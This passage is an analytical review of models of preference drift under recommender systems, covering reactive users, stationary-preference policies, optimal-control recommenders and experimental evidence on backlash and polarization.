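Users might also limit drift themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, assume that content affects people only if they click on it. After a click, the anchored update applies as before. Without a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the anchor and the present opinion, so the user drifts back toward the anchor. The paper requires the anchor to have at least as much weight as the present opinion, which excludes the example used above. However, a lone user returns to the anchor as long as its weight is positive.

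The theorems assume that the platform shows the same item u forever. A user who always clicks converges to a weighted average of the anchor and u. A user who steadily reduces their clicking to nothing returns to the anchor. An adaptive user divides time into blocks, clicks during the first part of each block, and shortens that part whenever a block ends with their opinion too far from the anchor. Eventually, this user's opinion at the start of each block stays within their chosen tolerance of the anchor.

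The tolerance is checked only at the start of each block, so a user's opinion can move further from the anchor within a block. In one simulation, α is 0.25, β is 0.20, the anchor is −1 and the item is at +1. Each block has eight steps, and the tolerance is 0.1. A user who always clicks ends up at 0.375, on the other side of the issue. The adaptive user reduces their clicking from eight items per block to five and then to two. From then on, they start each block within about 0.01 of the anchor and meet the tolerance at every check, but in every block the two clicks move them across the issue to 0.32 before they drift back.

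A user who follows the adaptive policy forgoes three-quarters of the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh measure a user's satisfaction as a weighted difference between the reward from clicking and the distance from the anchor. With equal weights and a reward of 1 per click, always clicking scores −0.19 and the adaptive policy scores 0.12. These scores count the distance only at the start of a block. If it were averaged over the whole block, the adaptive policy would score about −0.09, which is still better than always clicking.

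#### When friends keep clicking

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extends the model to a social network. The user now clicks with some probability, which they divide by a fixed number whenever their opinion is too far from the anchor. The theorems assume that only one user behaves this way, that this user doesn't influence anyone else, and that everyone else clicks on everything.

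Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push the user past their tolerance, the click probability falls to zero with probability 1. The rule cuts this probability when the user exceeds the tolerance and never raises it again. If the probability stayed above some positive level, the user would eventually make enough clicks in a row to exceed the tolerance, which would trigger another cut.

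They also conclude that the user eventually stops clicking and, without social influence, returns to the anchor with probability 1, but this doesn't follow. For a user without friends, only clicks can push the opinion past the tolerance, so infinitely many cuts require infinitely many clicks. The clicks become rarer but never end, and each one moves the user away from the anchor for a while. The user's *expected* opinion does return to the anchor, by the theorem on expected opinions.

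Friends limit how much drift a user can prevent by clicking less. Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.1, everyone's anchor is −1 and the item is at +1. Users who always click end up at about 0.11. A user who hardly ever clicks still ends up at about −0.78, because their friends have moved and influence them. Avoiding clicks therefore prevents about 80% of the drift. With a reward of 1 per click, giving up the content is worthwhile only if the user puts less than about 47% of the total weight on the content and the rest on avoiding drift.

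Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also prove a sufficient condition for the adaptive policy to be better over a limited period. They use only simulations to study platforms that explore. In these simulations, the platform sometimes found an item closer to the user's opinion, so the user had less reason to cut back. However, the platform had little reason to respond to the user's caution, because it judged items by the clicks of all 100 users, and the other 99 clicked on everything.

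## The view that a recommender can keep preferences where they started

Under biased assimilation, a recommender can eventually get top ratings by repeating almost any item the user likes, however this changes the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern therefore find ratings an unsatisfying goal, and in the second half of their paper they replace it with *stationary preferences*. The recommender's reward at each step is then p(t)·p(0), the inner product of the user's current and initial tastes. This is 1 if the taste has not moved and 0 if it has turned through a right angle.

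An item identical to p(0) would earn a perfect score, but few catalogs will contain one for every user.

### Why the closest item fails

The obvious substitute is the closest available item, which we suppose lies 30° from the user's taste. Each showing turns the user toward it, so the reward falls from 1 to cos 30°, or 0.866, and regret then grows by 0.134 per step. With a step size of η = 0.1, regret is about 132 after 1,000 steps and about 1,340 after 10,000. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating any single item other than p(0) makes regret grow at least in proportion to time, whether the step size is constant or shrinking.

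The statement has two exceptions that the paper doesn't mention. Items exactly at a right angle to the user's taste, or exactly opposite to it, never move it. A platform could therefore achieve perfect stationarity by showing people only things they are indifferent to. Stationarity makes sense as a goal only alongside some requirement that users like what they see.

### Balancing one pull against another

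Dean and Morgenstern solve this by drawing items at random, choosing the probabilities so that the pulls on the user cancel. Suppose the catalog has one item 30° to the left of p(0) and another 30° to the right, and the recommender tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between them. If the first axis points along p(0), the items are (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5).

The change that an item q makes to the user's taste p before rescaling equals η times the matrix qqᵀ applied to p, where qqᵀ is q multiplied by its own transpose. For the two items, the matrices are

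[0.75, 0.43; 0.43, 0.25] and [0.75, −0.43; −0.43, 0.25],

with a semicolon separating the rows. In their average the 0.43s cancel, leaving 0.75 along p(0) and 0.25 at right angles to it. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the average matrix, and p(0) is its *dominant eigenvector*, the direction that the matrix stretches most. An average update multiplies the part of the user's taste along p(0) by 1 + 0.75η and the sideways part by 1 + 0.25η. After rescaling, a small sideways deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 0.95 for η = 0.1, so it halves every 15 steps or so. The starting taste has become an asymptotically stable fixed point of the average update.

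With the items at ±60°, the eigenvalues swap to 0.25 along p(0) and 0.75 across it. The starting taste is still a fixed point of the average update, but it is unstable. Once chance moves the user slightly toward one item, they like it more and the other less, and deviations grow as fast as they shrank before. The user's taste ends up nearly at a right angle to where it began, so they like one item and dislike the other. At ±45°, the eigenvalues are equal and the items are perpendicular, like the two messages in the example by Gaitonde and colleagues. With a constant step size, the user's taste then wanders between the two items.

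Keeping preferences stationary lowers ratings. Repeating one of the ±30° items raises the user's affinity for the feed to 1, but their alignment with the original taste falls to 0.866. Mixing the two items keeps alignment close to 1 and affinity close to 0.866. The loss in ratings is smaller if the items are closer to the user. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar point about diversity in general. A recommender that picks new viewpoints which still match the user's other tastes should lose less engagement than one that adds content at random.

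### Which catalogs allow it

Dean and Morgenstern give two conditions on the item set. Before applying these conditions, they replace every item the user dislikes with its opposite, which leaves the update unchanged.

The starting taste must then lie in the *conical hull* of the items, meaning that it is a weighted sum of items with no negative weights. In the plane, this requires an item on each side of p(0), or one pointing exactly along it. The probabilities of showing each item follow from these weights. For example, with items at 20° on one side and 40° on the other, the recommender should show the closer one about 60% of the time.

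The hull condition makes p(0) an eigenvector, but not necessarily the dominant one. The *dominance* condition limits the weight on each item according to how well the item matches p(0) and how much it overlaps with the other items in use. For two items on opposite sides of p(0) in the plane, this means they must be less than 90° apart, so ±30° works and ±60° does not. A platform can check both conditions efficiently with standard optimization software, which can also find the probabilities that maximize the gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

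With more dimensions, the hull condition is harder to meet and dominance is easier. In 20 dimensions, a typical taste needs at least 20 items around it to meet the hull condition. If items point in random directions, 38 of them give a 50% chance of meeting it, and 60 make it almost certain. If 20 items surround the user evenly, the sideways stretching is spread over 19 directions, so p(0) stays dominant as long as the items are within about 77° of it.

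Because disliked items count as their opposites, some of these mixtures could in principle keep a preference in place by showing the user disliked items that push it from several sides at once. The regret bound excludes such mixtures because it requires the items in use to be *self-aligned*, meaning that no two are more than 90° apart and none is more than 90° from p(0).

Self-alignment also gives a deterministic guarantee. Each recommendation moves the user toward an item they like, so their taste stays a positive mixture of p(0) and the items shown. It is therefore never further from p(0) than the furthest of those items. With items at ±30°, the user stays within 30° of their starting taste for any step size and any order of items.

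### Testing the guarantee with numbers

To prove convergence to the starting preference p(0) itself, Dean and Morgenstern use a stronger theorem from statistics. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. Oja's method does this by processing one data point at a time, and its update is the biased-assimilation rule with data points in place of items. The theorem, from Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward's *Streaming k-PCA* (2021), shows how fast the method converges.

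Translated to preferences, the theorem covers users with the shrinking step size η/(t + s). Let v be the dominant eigenvector, λ₁ and λ₂ the two largest eigenvalues, T the number of steps and δ the accepted chance of failure. The user must start within 45° of v, and the theorem requires

η ≥ 8/(λ₁ − λ₂) and s ≥ 1 + 2C²η²M²·log(2CMTη/δ).

M measures the spread of the items, and C is a constant of which the paper reveals only that it is below 175. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step up to T satisfies

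1 − (p(t)·v)² ≤ 4e²·(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t).

The left side is the squared sine of the angle between the user and the target.

In the ±30° example, the gap between the eigenvalues is 0.5, so η must be at least 16, and M is 0.75. With C at its upper limit of 175, the factor in front of the logarithm is 8.82 million. For a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 34, so s must be about 300 million. A squared sine is never more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until t is nearly 29 times s, or about 8.6 billion interactions, which would take more than 270 years at one per second. A simpler argument, that the user can't leave the space between the items, already caps the squared sine at 0.25, so the theorem adds nothing until its bound falls below that, after about 37 billion interactions.

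A user with these values would hardly need protecting, because the platform would have to show them the same item about 13 million times to halve the tangent of the angle between their preferences and the item.

The bound would be much tighter if the true value of C were smaller, because s depends on the square of C. If C were 1, s would be about 5,200 and the bound would drop below 1 after about 150,000 interactions.

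The policy probably works far better than the theorem guarantees. For a user with η = 16 and s = 160, whose first step size is 0.1, an approximation that assumes small deviations gives a typical distance from p(0) under the coin toss that peaks at about 7°, falls to about 3° after 1,000 items and reaches 1° after 10,000. This is only one symmetric example, but it suggests that the enormous numbers come from the proof rather than the policy.

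A harder problem is that η and s describe the user. In statistics, the analyst sets the step size, but according to *Streaming PCA* (2026), the best rate requires a constant of at least the order of 1/(λ₁ − λ₂), and analysts rarely know the gap λ₁ − λ₂ in advance. A recommender can compute the gap from its own probabilities, but it can't increase a user's η. Dean and Morgenstern suggest reaching a large s by showing one fixed item for long enough. With C at 175, this would take several hundred million showings of an item that pulls the user away from p(0).

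When the target is exactly p(0), the full regret bound grows with the square of the logarithm of T, because the required s grows with the logarithm of T. They describe the bound as logarithmic in T, which is true only for a fixed s.

#### Constant step sizes

If the user's step size never shrinks, their taste never converges, because each new item moves it by a noticeable amount, but it can still stay close to where it started. With η = 0.1 and items at ±30°, the typical deviation is about 8° under the same approximation. The average loss is then roughly 0.009 per step, compared with 0.134 for repeating one item, so regret still grows in proportion to time, but about 15 times more slowly.

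The recommender can also keep preferences near p(0) without randomness. If it strictly alternated the two items, the user would never be more than about 2.3° from p(0) and would eventually swing 1.2° to either side. Dean and Morgenstern note that a planned sequence could in principle be computed for any catalog, but that the calculation quickly becomes unwieldy.

### Recovering the starting taste from ratings

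To choose the probabilities, the platform needs to know the user's starting taste, p(0). It has only ratings to work from, and showing an item to get a rating changes the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown span the whole space, the ratings determine p(0) *locally*, meaning that no other starting taste close to the true one would produce the same ratings.

With noiseless ratings and a known step size η, the platform can do better than this by undoing every update exactly. After each item, the rescaling divides the user's vector by √(1 + (2η + η²)·y²), where y is the rating the user just gave, so the platform can calculate the divisor. Suppose η is 1, the first item is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), and the user rates them 0.6 and 0.555. The first rating is the first entry of p(0). It also gives a divisor of 1.442, so the second entry of p(0) was 0.555 × 1.442,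 or 0.8. The only starting taste that fits both ratings is therefore (0.6, 0.8).

When ratings are noisy, their timing matters. As a user moves toward an item, their other interests shrink, so the platform has to magnify later ratings, along with any errors in them, to recover the original values. For a user who starts 60° from an item and sees it 20 times at η = 0.1, an error in the next rating can become about 3.5 times as large in the estimate of p(0). Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

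Small errors in the estimate of p(0) cause only small losses. If the platform aims 5° away from the true p(0) and the user settles there, the loss is 0.004 per step. The paper's bound allows a loss of 0.087 per step because it uses the distance between the two vectors.

### Writing drift into the objective

Another approach is to let the recommender weigh drift against engagement. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend the anchored model of Rossi and colleagues to many users and topics, in continuous time. For one user and one topic, the opinion x changes at the rate

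dx/dt = a·(b − x) + (u − x),

where b is the anchor, a is its strength and u is the position of the recommended content. The anchor here is the user's inner belief on the topic, and the opinion can start somewhere else. In the full model, friends' opinions also pull on the user, and opinions on related topics affect each other.

The recommender chooses u to minimize a total cost over unlimited time. In the version that Mariano and Frasca published in July 2026, the cost per unit of time for a single user is

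−E·x·u + P·x² + D·(x − x̄)² + F·u² + G·(u − x)².

The first term of the objective rewards engagement, defined as agreement between opinion and content. The others penalize extreme opinions, distance from a baseline x̄, strong recommendations, and content far from the user's present view. The baseline is where opinions would settle if recommendations had no influence, which for an isolated user is the anchor. In a network, a further term penalizes differences between the content that neighbors see.

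#### The condition for stability

Rewarding engagement is risky because x·u grows when opinion and content become more extreme together. The penalties have to outgrow it, which they do if

D + P + G > (E + 2G)² / (4·(F + G)).

With many users and topics, this condition must hold for the smallest penalties and the largest engagement weight. The cost is then convex, a unique optimal policy exists, and opinions converge under that policy.

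In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) design recommenders that meet the condition. Their example has 20 users, three topics and the weights E = 0.6, P = 0.4, D = 1, F = 1.5 and G = 0.8. With these weights, the left side of the condition is 2.2 and the right side is about 0.53. The condition would still hold with a weight on engagement of up to about 2.9.

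However, keeping preferences stable is a different goal from keeping them where they started. With the weights above, the optimal policy moves a user who starts at their anchor of 0.5, with an anchor strength of 0.3, to about 0.24, because the penalties on extreme opinions and strong content both favor neutrality. If E rises to about 2.04, the user stays at 0.5. If E is 2.8, which still satisfies the condition, the user moves to about 1.69, more than three times as far from neutral as at the start. (The model places no limit on opinions.) A platform that wants people to stay where they are has to tune the weights for that purpose or make D much larger than everything else.

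#### When the optimal policy is unstable or missing

The July paper catalogs what can go wrong when the condition fails. In one case the best policy drives opinions to infinity. The published example uses two topics and violates the paper's own assumption about how topics are linked, but the same failure can occur with one topic. Let the anchor be 0 with strength 1, and let the weights add up to a cost of (u − 3x)². This cost is never negative, and it is zero whenever the content is three times as strong as the user's opinion, so showing such content is optimal. Under this policy the opinion follows dx/dt = x and grows exponentially from any starting point other than 0. The cost stays at zero because the reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties.

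In another case, no optimal policy exists. Suppose the anchor is 0 with strength 2, the user starts at 1, and the cost is 3x² − 4xu + u². If the recommender sets u = (3 − ε)·x with ε > 0, the opinion fades at rate ε and the total cost is −1 + ε/2. Reducing ε always lowers the total cost, which is −0.95 at ε = 0.1 and −0.995 at ε = 0.01. But at ε = 0 the opinion never fades, and the total cost jumps to 0. The recommender can get arbitrarily close to −1 but cannot reach it.

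In the remaining examples, which involve more than one topic, an optimal policy can still let the opinion on one topic grow without limit. Adding nonzero anchors doesn't necessarily prevent this. In an example with ten users, the average opinion on one topic doubles every 1.4 units of time while the differences between users stabilize, so the group moves to an extreme together. With other weights and anchors, the equations have no solution of the intended form, which is a fixed response to opinions plus a constant.

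These failures require content of unlimited strength. Mariano and Frasca prove that opinions in their model are stable under any constant recommendation, which implies that opinions stay bounded if the content does. In the runaway example above, a catalog limited to positions between −1 and 1 could not keep the user beyond 0.5. On a real platform, the same badly chosen weights would more plausibly push people toward the most extreme positions in the catalog than to infinity. Mariano and Frasca say their model needs to be extended to include limits on the available content.

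### What each approach must know about the user

The randomized policy needs only each user's starting taste and the item vectors. Once the platform has chosen the probabilities, it doesn't have to track the user's taste or estimate η, although the guarantee depends on both η and s. But because the policy never checks how the user's taste has changed, it depends entirely on biased assimilation describing people correctly.

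The control approach responds to what happens, but it requires much more information. Mariano and Frasca assume that the recommender has every user's current opinion on every topic, the strength of each anchor, who influences whom, and how topics affect each other. They acknowledge that a platform would have to estimate all of this from sparse and noisy data. In general, the optimal recommendation for one person depends on the opinions of everyone in the network, which means 60 numbers in the example with 20 users. Their September design reduces this by basing each group's recommendations only on its own members and the groups connected to it, but it performs somewhat worse.

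Neither approach has a proof that it works from clicks alone.

### Do starting preferences deserve protection?

The taste a person brings to a platform is partly the product of earlier influences, possibly including other recommenders. If that taste is narrow, or hateful, or something the person would like to outgrow, it is hard to see why a platform should preserve it. For example, if a friend's enthusiasm moves a user 10° toward jazz, the randomized policy (the ±30° mixture with η = 0.1) will undo about half of that change within 15 items. A policy meant to avoid manipulation would then partly reverse a change that the user had made elsewhere.

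The objection has little force within Dean and Morgenstern's model, because only recommendations change tastes there, so a user's starting taste is also the one they would have had without the platform. Dean and Morgenstern recommend stationary policies for settings where changing people's preferences would be unacceptable, and they list preferences that evolve on their own as a question for later work. Some users may also want to keep their current preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model users who skip recommendations for this reason, and the starting point matters to these users because they have chosen it.

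For everyone else, a better reply is to choose a target other than the user's starting preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and objects to shifts that are large or rapid and that come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. It measures a shift by comparing the user's preferences under the recommender with those they would have developed under a baseline policy. The baseline x̄ in the control papers is a simple version of this idea, since it allows for the influence of friends and related topics.

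This goal seems more defensible, but it gives up much of stationarity's mathematical appeal. A platform can try to recover p(0) from early ratings, but it can never observe what the same person would have come to like under a different feed. *Constructive Alignment* also accepts that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

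## The first dispute: how preferences respond to content

Whether starting preferences need protecting depends on how content changes them, and the theorems make conflicting assumptions about that. Suppose a platform shows a user the same item at every step, so the recommender makes no choices. If interest grows by a tenth at each showing, a liking of 0.3 reaches about 2 after 20 showings. Under biased assimilation on the sphere with η = 0.1, the same liking reaches 0.90 after 20 showings and can never pass 1. Under averaging with an anchor, using the earlier weights of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, it levels off at 0.53. If the user gets bored, it ends up below 0.3.

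Under unbounded reinforcement or an anchor, changing the recommender often makes less difference than changing the rule for how preferences respond to content. The recommender matters more when preferences lie on the sphere, where greedy selection moves the user's preferences all the way to an item and a balanced mixture can keep them near where they began.

The table compares the four rules when one item repeats. Feedback is positive if a small change in liking leads to further change in the same direction, and negative if later steps shrink the initial change.

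| | Unbounded reinforcement | Reinforcement on a sphere | Averaging with an anchor | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the feedback | Positive | Positive, within a fixed length | Negative | Negative |
| Fixed points | Indifference to the item | The item, its opposite, and every taste at a right angle to it | One point between the anchor and the item | The base liking minus a constant |
| Stability | Unstable | Item and opposite asymptotically stable, the rest unstable | Asymptotically stable | Asymptotically stable |
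| Liking after 20 showings, starting at 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Liking after 20 showings, starting at −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.90 | 0.13 | −0.50 |
| What to measure | Whether dislikes deepen while unrelated interests stay the same | Whether dislikes deepen while unrelated interests shrink | Whether dislikes soften, then return after a break | Whether liked items lose their appeal, then recover after a break |

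Counting clicks would not distinguish the first two columns. With the click curve that Jiang and colleagues use, an interest of 10 already gives a click probability of 99.995%, so further growth would barely change the number of clicks. Measuring interest in other topics would be a better test, because a growing interest shrinks unrelated ones on the sphere but not in Jiang and colleagues' model.

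### Boredom as negative feedback

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, which starts at zero. At each step, leaving out random noise, it changes to

s(t+1) = ρ · (s(t) + u(t)),

where u is 1 if the platform shows the item and 0 if it doesn't. The retention factor ρ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how slowly satiation fades. The user's enjoyment of the item is b − λ·s, where b is their base liking and λ is the strength of the effect.

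If the item appears at every step, the update has a slope of ρ, so satiation converges to ρ/(1 − ρ). With b = 3, λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the first showing is worth 3, the second 1.5 and the third 0.75, and the value approaches zero. After a break of three steps, the item is worth about 2.6 again. (The boredom column in the table uses λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.)

In the reinforcement models, a user who likes an item is shown it more often and comes to like it more. Here each showing makes the user like the item less, so a greedy recommender soon switches to another. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and ρ, the greedy recommender shows them in a fixed rotation, and no other order gives more total enjoyment. In the example above, each showing is worth about 2 in the long run if two items alternate, but almost nothing if one item is repeated.

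When items differ, a greedy recommender can lose value by repeating the favorite too soon. Suppose λ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and the platform has three steps. The favorite is worth 1.75 when fresh and the alternative is worth 1. A greedy recommender shows the favorite twice, after which the two items tie at 1, for a total of 4. Showing the favorite, then the alternative, then the favorite again gives 4.25.

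Interest does not run away in this model, partly because the base liking b never changes. If clicks reinforce b, satiation may not be enough to prevent runaway interest. Suppose b rises after each click and falls by the same amount after each pass, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, and satiation lowers the chance of a click. Without satiation, the tipping point between growing liking and growing dislike is zero. With λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it rises to 3 if the item appears at every step, but only to about 0.1 if it appears every fifth step. Above the tipping point, interest still runs away because satiation can subtract only a limited amount. Below it, satiation makes lasting dislike more likely.

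Repeated exposure probably makes people both like content more and tire of it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* reviews experiments in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute, and enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. In another experiment it reviews, each extra exposure to pictures of invented products raised the rated attractiveness of their shape by about 0.2 points out of 7. The song and painting experiments measured enjoyment within a single sitting, so a temporary fall could occur alongside a slower rise.

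### Do people move away from what they dislike?

The geometric theorems about two opposed camps depend on users moving away from content they dislike. Hązła et al. and Dandekar et al. both base their rules on an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. The participants were 48 Stanford undergraduates, half in favor of capital punishment and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding the opposite, along with criticisms of each.

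Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents 1.7 points further against, on a scale from −8 to 8. However, when students had read only a study's main finding, both groups reported moving toward it. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points in favor after the finding that capital punishment deters, and supporters 0.7 points against after the contrary one. They reported moving away from the opposing finding only after reading the study's details and criticisms.

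Lord and colleagues asked students to estimate how much their own attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. They also gave every student both sides, so no group read only one side or nothing. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence infrequently made moderate views more extreme. They distinguish this from a neutral person forming a moderate view, which can also look like polarization.

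Guess and Coppock ran three experiments with the comparison groups that the 1979 design lacked, reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). They defined backlash as a change in the opposite direction to the information, and looked for it separately among people who already agreed and people who already disagreed.

In one experiment, 686 people (the corrected number from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) read two reports about capital punishment. The reports were randomly assigned, and each found that capital punishment reduces crime, increases it or has no clear effect. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two reports of a reduction ended up about one point higher than people who read two reports of an increase. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of capital punishment.

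As in 1979, participants who read one report from each side also estimated how much their own views had changed. They described the same polarization, with shifts about twice as large as those reported then. But both supporters and opponents believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than people who read two inconclusive reports, although only the effect for opponents was clearly different from zero. So people's own accounts of how they had changed were misleading.

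The other experiments gave similar results. Among people who favored a higher minimum wage, watching two videos against an increase lowered the wage they preferred by $1.70, compared with watching one video from each side. Shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, evidence against gun control hardly changed people's views on specific policies, but it cut support for stricter laws among gun-control supporters by about 7 percentage points. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these averages could hide individuals who moved in the opposite direction.

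#### Discounting is different from moving away

These results are a bigger problem for the geometric rule than for Dandekar and colleagues' rule. Under the geometric rule, a single disliked message pushes the user away, which is the effect Guess and Coppock looked for and didn't find. Under Dandekar and colleagues' rule, a person who hears only the opposing side moves toward it, and polarization comes from discounting the opposing part of a mixture.

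Students' ratings in 1979 fit this kind of discounting, but it has to be strong to polarize anyone. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1 and a feed contains equal numbers of articles at +1 and −1. Suppose also that users weight each article by their chance of clicking it in Rossi and colleagues' model, and that an article's pull is proportional to its weight times its distance from the user's opinion. A user at 0.5 gives three times as much weight to articles on their own side, but the opposing articles are three times as far away, so the pulls cancel. The same happens at every opinion, so only steeper discounting produces polarization.

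The evidence on mixtures is less clear than that on one-sided messages. In the minimum-wage experiment, one of the four mixed pairs of videos raised the standard deviation of preferred wages from $2.77 to $4.28. Polarization could explain this increase, but so could some people moving further than others in the same direction.

### When people do move away

Hązła and colleagues support their rule by citing a field experiment from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media and organizations on the other side.

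Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate was 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every question about the posts. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was indistinguishable from zero. The geometric rule requires both groups to move away.

Even for Republicans, the reason for the reaction is uncertain. The theorems assume that users react against the position itself, but Bail and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the prominent people who wrote the messages.

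Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested whether earlier experiments had missed backlash because they used issues participants cared too little about. They asked people for their most deeply held positions and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments tailored to each person. In three experiments with civil arguments, participants did not polarize and sometimes moderated their views. In two more, the model also wrote hostile attacks on people's positions, which polarized participants. The last experiment compared both styles with a placebo and found that civil arguments made people less certain, while hostile ones made their positions more extreme.

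Under the geometric rule, the direction of movement depends only on affinity, so a polite argument and an insult that express the same position have the same effect. Velez and Liu's results suggest that a realistic rule needs to include tone. Repulsion might still be common on a platform where most disagreement is hostile.

A person's stake in the subject can also matter. *When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,576 people read research summaries saying either that violent video games increase aggression or that they have no effect on it. People who seldom played moved toward whatever they had read. More frequent players kept their belief that the games don't increase aggression, and the heaviest players, after reading that they do, came to believe that the games reduce it. This is the clearest case here of a message moving people in the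 opposite direction, but it concerns a belief about a fact, and only the most invested participants moved that way.

If most users move toward content they dislike, shared messages reduce disagreement. Under plain averaging with a weight of 0.1 on content, each shared message shrinks the gap between any two users by 10%, regardless of the message's position, and the two camps never form. The theorem that greedy personalization moves each user to a single item depends much less on repulsion, because a greedy recommender mostly shows users content they like, and both rules move users toward content they like.

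### Rules built from psychological findings

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* turns effects that psychologists have documented into update rules. Mere exposure becomes plain averaging toward the item. Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline, becomes a pull toward a fixed preference vector regardless of what the user sees. Applying both at once gives exactly the anchored rule. The anchor is the user's long-term baseline, which may differ from their taste when they joined the platform.

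The third effect is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what rewards them. The user compares each item with a weighted average of their past ratings, moves toward the item if it was better than expected, and moves toward its opposite if it was worse. (The printed formula reverses the sign of this comparison.) In simulations with a greedy recommender, liking for an item grew until expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then started a decline that left the user with almost no interest in anything, until liking for another item began to grow. Preferences kept cycling this way instead of settling or growing without limit. The psychological literature that the paper reviews contains no evidence of such cycles, so this prediction may point to a fault in the formula.

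The paper proves that preferences stay bounded under any mixture of the three effects, and it calls models that predict unbounded interest implausible. But bounded preferences can still drift far. Tastes on the sphere, for example, can move all the way to an item. The paper does not carry out the method's last step, which is to test each rule's predictions against data from a working recommender.

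### Measuring tastes outside the recommender

Most of these experiments involve one sitting, while the theorems concern long sequences. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* comes closer, because its participants read an article every day for two weeks. One group read articles favorable to dietary supplements, another read unfavorable ones, and a control group read about an unrelated subject. Stated attitudes in the first two groups moved in the direction of the articles, and the effect did not detectably depend on initial attitudes. Under biased assimilation, skeptics should have moved away from the favorable articles. The control group didn't change, so time and repeated questioning did not cause the shifts. However, few people care deeply about supplements, and an indirect measure of attitudes showed no change.

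In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a single repetition made skeptical claims seem less false even to participants who mostly accepted climate science. This result favors averaging over repulsion, though people can judge a claim true without wanting to see more like it.

To decide between the rules, researchers would have to randomly assign items to each person, including ones they dislike, and show those items repeatedly for weeks. They would measure tastes separately by having everyone rate a standard set of items that no recommender had selected. Clicks on recommendations can't replace these ratings, because a rising click rate could just mean that the platform's guesses have improved.

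If disliked items became more acceptable, both reinforcement rules would be wrong about dislike. If liked items lost their appeal, that would suggest boredom outweighs any reinforcement. Researchers would then withhold the items for several weeks and repeat the ratings. Anchored or bored participants should return toward their starting tastes, while participants whose tastes were reinforced should keep their new ones.

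There is already weak evidence of such a return. In follow-ups to two of their experiments, Guess and Coppock found that the effects lasted at least ten days but shrank somewhat. An anchor would explain the decline, but so would whatever else participants read in those ten days, so the longer experiment would need a control group that rates the same items without the repeated showings.

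## The second dispute: what optimizing immediate clicks adds to the drift

Drift may come from recommenders that pick whatever is most likely to get a click now. We can test this by swapping in a recommender that ignores clicks while keeping the user's response to recommendations the same.

| How the user responds | Random content | Content chosen for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded reinforcement | Interests run to extremes slowly | Interests run to extremes sooner, mostly in a few items |
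| Reinforcement on a sphere | If everyone sees the same content, users line up; if not, the result depends on the catalog | Each user who likes something converges to the nearest item |
| Plain averaging | Opinions fluctuate around the catalog's average | Opinions go to the extreme on the user's side |
| Averaging with an anchor | Opinions settle between the anchor and the catalog's average | Opinions shift toward whichever side is ahead |

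Reinforced tastes drift whether or not a recommender optimizes for immediate clicks. The degeneracy theorems of Jiang and colleagues hold for random recommendations, and in the model of Hązła and colleagues, two camps form without any recommender. Optimizing for immediate clicks changes how fast these users move and where they end up.

Optimizing immediate clicks doesn't always increase the drift. On the sphere, the greedy choice is the item closest to the user's taste, so among recommenders that repeat a single liked item, the greedy one turns that taste least. Random selection can turn it further than greedy selection does. With the earlier pair of items at ±60°, choosing between them with a coin toss turns the user's taste by nearly 90°, compared with only 60° under greedy selection.

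A random feed also causes averaging users to drift, but toward the middle of the catalog. In the example by De Pasquale and colleagues, matched content sends opinions to 0 or 1, while purely random content would keep them near 0.5. Making 20% of the content random only partly reduces the drift toward the extremes. A user who stays above 0.5 then sees content that averages 0.9, so their expected opinion moves toward 0.9.

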